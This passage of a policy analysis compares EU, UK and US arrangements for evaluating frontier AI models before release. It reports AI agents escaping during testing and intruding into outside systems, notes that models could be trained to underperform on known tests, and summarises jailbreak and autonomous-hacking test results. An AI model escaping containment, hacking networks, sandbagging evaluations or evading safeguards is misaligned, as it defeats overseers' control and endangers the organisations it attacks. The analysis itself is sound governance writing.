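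The objection about timing is more serious, at least for models whose weights the developer publishes, because regulators cannot recall the copies after release. The Code could have required the full report some weeks before such a release, though this would have delayed developers.

### The AI Office's powers

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage informally with developers. It has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

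Its first power is to request information. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) covers the documentation the Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

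Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This prevents the developer from learning which tests they run and preparing the model for those tests.

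The third power, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, is to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. For a restriction or recall, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate." If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

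The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Refusing to hand over information or give access to a model can also lead to a fine.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This power is the closest the EU has to a veto before release. To use it, the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

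This is still an emergency power. The developer can release the model unless the Commission intervenes, and the Commission would have to know enough about an unreleased model to show a probable infringement. The order might also face a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under articles that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that a ban on release goes further.

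### The scientific panel

A panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission selects its members, who must have no ties to AI developers. They can help develop tests, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

The panel's most distinctive power is to issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified that way. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must give reasons.

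After an alert, the Commission "may exercise the powers" of investigation and enforcement, according to RGPD's *Article 90*, but it doesn't have to. An alert still creates a record that the Commission received a reasoned warning, which would make inaction harder to defend if something went wrong. The panel cannot delay a release itself. If it learned of a dangerous model a week before launch, it would have to gather a majority and then persuade the Commission to use its emergency power.

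### AI systems under the AI Office's supervision

The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for many finished products. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been the only authority that supervises two groups of AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

The first consists of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. ChatGPT is an example because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. A national authority still supervises a CV tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model. National authorities also supervise AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, as well as systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

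The second group consists of AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission already supervises these platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. In both groups, the AI Office supervises the provider but not the provider's customers. If an employer misuses a tool from one of these providers, the national authority still handles the case.

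For these systems, the AI Office can inspect business premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties until a company complies. It can enter only premises in the EU, which makes this power less useful against companies that do most of their development in the United States. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will, and explain any refusal.

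The Commission's November 2025 proposal would also have had the AI Office organise and carry out the pre-market assessment of high-risk systems in these groups where the Act requires an outside assessor. The Office could have passed the work to notified bodies. Under the final text, it remains responsible but must pass the work to them. The Commission can withdraw the task from a body that does it badly.

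Few systems will need such an assessment. Most AI in regulated products stays with national authorities, and biometrics is the only area of Annex III that can require an outside assessor. A typical case would be a large social network that adds software to read users' emotions from their faces without following harmonised standards that would let it assess the software itself. The rules for such high-risk systems start in December 2027, so no company has to undergo an assessment yet.

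### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

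In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The subjects she listed match those of the August requests, so these may be the same ones. They concerned the escape of an OpenAI agent during testing in July and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

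Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that the Act does not cover an accident during testing. The Commission's guidelines, however, apply the systemic-risk duties throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. If the narrower reading prevailed, the AI Office would have little authority over harm a model causes before release, even though the Act requires the developer to notify the Office about the model in advance.

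The Commission has threatened to go further. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, however, the Commission had visibly used only its power to request information. There was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation, an order to restrict a model or a fine.

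Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office won't use its stronger powers. Christoph compares the situation with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. He argues that online platforms still took that law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating, and he sees a similar dynamic between the AI Office and AI developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years." She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few developers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

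### The AI Office's independence

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. The definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page treats every reference to the AI Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission. The Office's officials therefore work for an institution that also negotiates trade agreements and wants more AI investment in Europe.

The arrangement protects the AI Office fairly well from developers' influence. Developers do not choose or pay the Office the way a manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, and the Office has a legal right to see their models. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

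Political pressure is harder to guard against. Most of the leading developers are American. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price." An order to withdraw an American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. The commissioners who would weigh the safety evidence also have to consider tariffs.

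A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but it would be much harder for anyone to challenge a decision not to act against a developer. A separate agency with a fixed budget and a protected director would be less exposed to trade disputes, though it might have less influence over large companies than the Commission does. Even without such an agency, the Commission could commit to publishing the panel's alerts, with confidential details removed, and its reasons whenever it decides not to act on one.

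## The United Kingdom: an expert institute without legal powers

Britain has no law that requires anyone to assess a frontier model before release. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests the most capable models with the developers' permission. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the institute cannot demand a model's weights or fine a developer that refuses, but it has tested unreleased models since 2024.

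### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers.

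The founding paper gave two reasons for testing by a public body. First, companies did most testing internally, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work requires secret knowledge. For example, testers need to know how to make nerve agents to judge whether a model's advice on them would help an attacker.

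The UK government also limited the institute's role from the start. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The 2023 plan had included tests for biased outputs and discrimination. Nobody at the institute now has the job of finding out whether a CV-screening tool treats women fairly. That is the job of the data protection and equality regulators, who usually act after the tool is in use. Because no statute sets out the institute's duties, ministers could change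 its remit without asking Parliament.

### One test from start to finish

Before releasing an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, Anthropic gave access to the British institute and its American counterpart, which tested the model together.

Anthropic did this voluntarily. At Bletchley a year earlier, leading developers had agreed that governments should test their models before and after release, but the agreement set no minimum period or level of access. The institute therefore has to negotiate with each developer which version its testers will get, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Ideally, testers get the model without safeguards to measure what it can do, and also with safeguards to measure how hard it is for a malicious user to exploit those capabilities.

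The two institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and then its safeguards. They ran the same tests on older models to see how much more the new one could do. The British team gave it 47 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. It succeeded 36% of the time on those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, compared with 29% for the best older model. The testers also tried jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), some public and some their own, and routinely obtained answers it should have refused to give.

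The institutes told Anthropic their findings before the launch. The tests had no pass mark, so nobody could say that the model had failed. Anthropic alone decided whether to release the model, and did so on 22 October. The institutes published their technical report on 19 November, so people had been using the model for four weeks before they could read an independent assessment. The institutes cautioned in the report that they had had limited time for testing and that their findings were preliminary.

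Developers do act on some findings. From May 2025 OpenAI let the institute attack its safeguards against biological misuse and gave it non-public details of how they worked. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed some of the weaknesses by changing its software or retraining the filters that screen requests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Outsiders can't tell how many of these the developers left unfixed.

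### What the tests have found

#### Safeguards

In May 2024 the institute published results for five unnamed language models. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even without any special effort to get them.

The safeguards of later models took longer to defeat. The institute measures this by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. For requests related to biological weapons, the experts needed about 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one, roughly 40 times as long. However, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

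The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, which developers have worked especially hard to prevent. Seven hours of expert work would put off a casual user but not a determined group, and anyone who finds a technique can pass it on. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for the technique and block it.

Open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published, lack this protection because users can remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep that level of hacking ability from the public for only about half a year. The institute can test an open-weight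 model without anyone's permission, but it gets the model at the same time as everyone else unless the developer shares it early.

#### The Zero Energy network

Models completed about a tenth of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. Success on single tasks is weak evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to get from a first foothold to a final target.

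In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", which simulates a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest is Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this simulation has stronger security controls and its builders did not plant a way in, so a model has to find weaknesses they did not know they had left.

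The institute published its results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No human helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

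Four test conditions limit what follows from this:

- The models ran with their cyber safeguards off. The result therefore applies to someone who steals the model or gets past its safeguards, and to the developer's own staff, but not to an ordinary customer.
- No security team was watching the network. In a real company, defenders might notice an intruder within those five hours.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. It is unclear how much this helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain the whole difference between the models.
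- All the runs were on one network. Succeeding 23 times on the same network shows that the models are reliable, but not that they could break into most companies.

Even so, the institute describes the progress from a small, weakly defended network to a hardened one in eight months as a rapid advance in cyber capability. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The government could warn potential victims, but it had no legal means of restricting the model, which OpenAI had already launched in November.

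### Seventeen days without access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies."

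*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In May 2024, a Commons committee was already concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, according to a summary on Wired-Gov.

The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer.

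The American concern was understandable, because if a new model can find unknown weaknesses in government computers, officials will want to repair them before more people get to use it. But the episode showed that the institute depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the developers'. The White House made a request, and no British law gave the companies a reason to refuse it. Tests before release often have to fit into a few weeks, so a seventeen-day gap could take up most of the institute's time with a model.

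A British statute could make early access a condition of offering a model in the UK. This would make access harder to withdraw but couldn't guarantee it. The companies would have had a legal duty to weigh against the White House's wishes, but they might also have launched later in Britain, or not at all. A British delay would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model against British targets. The EU has a legal right of access and a much larger market, yet it still has to take American retaliation into account.

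### The law that never came

In August 2023, before the institute existed, the Commons technology committee urged the Sunak government to commit that November to a "tightly focused" AI law. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the committee warned that the coming election would otherwise delay any such law until the end of 2025. The government did not take the advice.

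Labour won the election in July 2024 and promised "highly targeted" legislation within weeks. In November 2024, Kyle said it would come "next year" (debate in Parallel Parliament, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*). There was still no bill in September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*).

A minister explained the slow pace of regulation in committee evidence published by UK Parliament, saying that the government had first built up expertise in the public sector, notably at the institute, and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a technology that changes so fast. This is a fair objection to writing technical thresholds into law, since the EU's computing threshold may already be missing some capable models. It is a weaker objection to a power to see models before release, because that power would not go out of date as models improve.

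The pressure grew after OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which the escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body that would regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

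#### Ten gaps

The most detailed proposals came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This committee of MPs had questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of those companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the institute itself. It praised the institute's work as invaluable but found ten gaps around it:

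1. no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
2. no legal power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of unreleased models inside companies
5. no duty to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
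8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

To fill the seventh gap, the committee proposed a regulator, separate from the institute, that could stop a model. Together with a duty to produce evidence before release, this would bring Britain close to approval regulation. It would be full approval regulation if developers had to wait for permission, and a weaker form if they could release a model unless the regulator objected.

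The first gap may be the hardest to fill. A regulator that halts a release will probably have to defend the decision in court, which requires a rule about how much risk is too much. The Zero Energy result showed that two models could break into a hardened network every time, but no British law determines whether a company may sell such a model, or with what safeguards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

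The fourth gap concerns harm that occurs before there is a product to assess. If British legislators wrote rules for training and testing from the start, they would avoid the EU's dispute over whether the law covers an accident like the one in July.

The committee doubted that rules for developers would be enough. It also suggested a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It noted that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models.

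### The letter to the Prime Minister

Eleven days after the committee's report, the institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks. The institute published the letter the next day at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to a summary of a Reuters report (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans*), Burnham cited the institute's finding that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, had sped up sharply in recent months.

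An assessment just before release can come too late. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build the next one can run a serious risk for months before it has anything to sell. The institute can learn about this only if the developer chooses to tell it.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans might soon play little or no part in developing AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals and other "bad actors". Britain will seek this agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its G20 presidency in 2027.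 Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Under these plans, the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, offer its expertise to other countries, and receive a share of new funding for testing and cyber defence. But Burnham only "asked" the companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The only bill in his announcement would tighten cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It would help protect the targets of an attack, but access to models would stay voluntary.

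An international agreement makes sense for a country whose most important developers are abroad, but Britain doesn't have to wait for one. For now, Britain is asking other governments to agree that independent experts should be able to check developers, although its own experts have no right to do so. By convention the government answers a committee's report within two months, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.

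### Whether the tester should be the regulator

If Britain creates a power to stop a release, it could give that power to the institute or to another body. The Commons committee wants a separate regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, also argues that the government's institute should not become a regulator.

OpenAI's cooperation illustrates the usual argument for separating testing from enforcement, which is that companies tell more to a body that can't punish them. The company showed the institute's testers how its safeguards worked so that the testers could attack them better. It might have been less open if the testers could also have blocked the product.

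A second argument against letting the institute rule on releases is that its staff would be judging repairs they had helped to design, since they find weaknesses and help developers fix them. For much the same reason, the EU forbids its notified bodies to work as consultants on the systems they assess.

Regulatory duties would also change the institute's work. A researcher can report that a result is preliminary or that a setup error affected it, but a regulator has to reach a decision that will survive an appeal, and may come to prefer tests that are easy to defend over those that reveal the most. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and worry that they could be overstretched even without these duties.

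On the other side, the events of September weaken the argument from goodwill, because the institute lost its access even though it had no power to punish anyone. Control over market entry would also give it the influence over developers' own testing that Carpenter and Ezell describe. Few people can test a frontier model, so two public bodies would compete for them, and a regulator that lost out would have to accept whatever the institute or the developer told it. Testers who found something alarming a few days before a launch would also have to persuade a second organisation to act.

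Separating the institute from the regulator may also protect developers' candour less than supporters hope. If the institute must pass all its findings to the regulator, developers will treat its testers as the regulator's inspectors. If it passes on nothing without the developer's consent, the regulator may approve a model that the institute knows to be dangerous. The committee's second gap raises a similar problem, because once a law compels developers to hand over their models, access no longer depends on their goodwill, and there is less of it to protect.

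British aviation offers a partial solution. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates why aircraft crash, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. The law restricts the disclosure of what witnesses tell the investigators, so that people speak freely, but the investigators publish their conclusions and the regulator can act on them. An AI law could keep a developer's technical secrets inside the institute while requiring the institute to report any dangerous capability or serious weakness to the regulator before the product is released. Developers would still have some reason to withhold information, but they would know in advance what the institute had to pass on.

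On balance, the case for two bodies looks stronger, mainly because the people who advise on a safeguard should not also rule on it. That case depends on the regulator having enough experts of its own to understand and question a finding.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute do relatively less testing before release and instead help to build a British industry of private assessors. The institute would help to set requirements for assessing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them. This would make Britain less reliant on one public body getting early access to models, and would help buyers of AI systems who need someone to check a particular product. But a private firm has no more right than the institute to see an unreleased model, so developers of frontier models would still decide who could test them before release.

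## The United States: voluntary federal testing before release

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government could enforce compulsory testing before release far more effectively than Britain could, but it hasn't made testing compulsory. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show some of their models to the security agencies before release. Yet less than two weeks after President Trump signed that order, Anthropic had to suspend a model it had already released because the government used its powers over exports.

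### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart that autumn.

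Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence".

According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for back doors in the models of "adversary" countries and compares American models with foreign ones.

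Another task is to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This fits badly with testing, because the staff who look for faults in American models work for a body that also defends those models' developers abroad.

### What developers agreed to provide

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with Anthropic and OpenAI, this brought the number of developers with agreements to five. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

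Until then the White House had mostly left developers alone. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* connects the change to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help.

Under the agreements described in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can evaluate models before and after public release and do research with the developers. Developers "frequently" supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Some testing can take place in classified settings. Experts from other parts of government, including the defence and energy departments and the National Institutes of Health, can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the centre doesn't need its own specialists in nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens.

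The government has not disclosed the details of the agreements, so outsiders don't know how much notice a developer has to give, whether testers can examine the weights, or whether a developer can leave at any time. The government also has not explained what it would do if a test went badly.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement gave no results, though the centre had published some reports, including the joint one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had also compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and one of its own, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. This comparison is useful for judging how far China is behind, but it is little help in judging whether a particular American model is safe to release.

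### The reports stop

The centre then stopped publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped. The latest entry in the centre's news list is an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the break probably came between mid-June and August. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

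The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been told to report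 informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the change think it could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. They would have less reason to worry if the centre still published its reports, since outsiders could then compare its findings with the government's decisions.

### Executive Order 14409

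Trump called off a signing ceremony for the order in May, after the White House had invited AI executives. The cancellation followed a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a new version, which *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. But the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to selected partners, and the final order gives it up to 30.

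#### The classified test

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

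The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model is covered. The director must first consult several officials, including Cairncross, Kratsios and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department helps design the process through NIST, but the order doesn't list it among those the director must consult about which models are covered. The centre that has the testing agreements is therefore not guaranteed a say in that decision.

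A developer in the EU can calculate before training whether its model will exceed the computing threshold, while an American developer has to ask the government. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a detailed hacking test would show an adversary which attacks the NSA considers feasible, and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them. The government could still publish a rough description of the threshold without revealing the tasks. The American approach has one advantage over the EU's, in that it measures what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it.

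#### Thirty days

Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could get it from 30 January. But thirty days is the maximum, and a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. The order also doesn't specify when the period would start if a developer released its model to the public without giving it to selected partners first.

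#### No licensing

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The framework therefore cannot become a system of mandatory approval before release, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". The government may test models, but the order gives it no power to block their release. Even if the NSA found that a model could break into a hospital network, section 3 would not require the developer to delay releasing it.

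However, the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including powers to restrict exports.

#### The missing risks

The classified test covers only cyber capability. A model that gave expert help with a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it for biological risks if the developer had signed an agreement with CAISI.

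Neither the order's test nor the centre's examples of risks include loss of human control or harmful manipulation, both of which developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess. The order also does nothing about discrimination, or about harm that occurs while the developer is still testing a model. The hacking ability of OpenAI's agents would not have been enough to bring their July escape under the order, because the government's access depends on a planned release.

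### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said it was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Talks on the next steps had begun, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't publish the document, the test metrics or a start date. It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

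By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it, but developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. Companies that know how the review works can prepare their models and plan their release dates, while smaller competitors find out only when they apply.

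CBS News confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

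Some kind of federal review was evidently under way by September, because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own testing. Outsiders can't tell which models have gone through the framework, what the testers found or whether any developer changed its plans as a result. Secret results help only the people who receive them, whereas Britain's institute published its Zero Energy results, which allowed other organisations to prepare for such attacks.

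### How the government stopped Fable 5

Anthropic and the government were already in conflict before the order. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the military from using its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House rejected any limits and banned military use of Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In the spring, Anthropic gave 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to help them repair their software, and wanted to add 70 more. The White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government.

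#### The order and its legal basis

In June the government went further. *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 13 June 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a government "export control directive", which also covered Mythos 5, another of its models. The company disputed the security concerns behind the directive.

Export controls, usually based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, let the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad. Sharing technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. An online service cannot easily check every user's citizenship, which may explain why a restriction on exports led Anthropic to suspend the model. It is less clear how rules written for goods and technical information apply to a model that stays on its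 developer's servers and only answers questions.

The 2018 Act also exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law under which companies can challenge government agencies in court. This exemption makes sense for keeping weapons technology from hostile states, since a public hearing could reveal secrets. It is less suitable for withdrawing a consumer product, because the company may have no effective way to contest the evidence.

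#### How it ended

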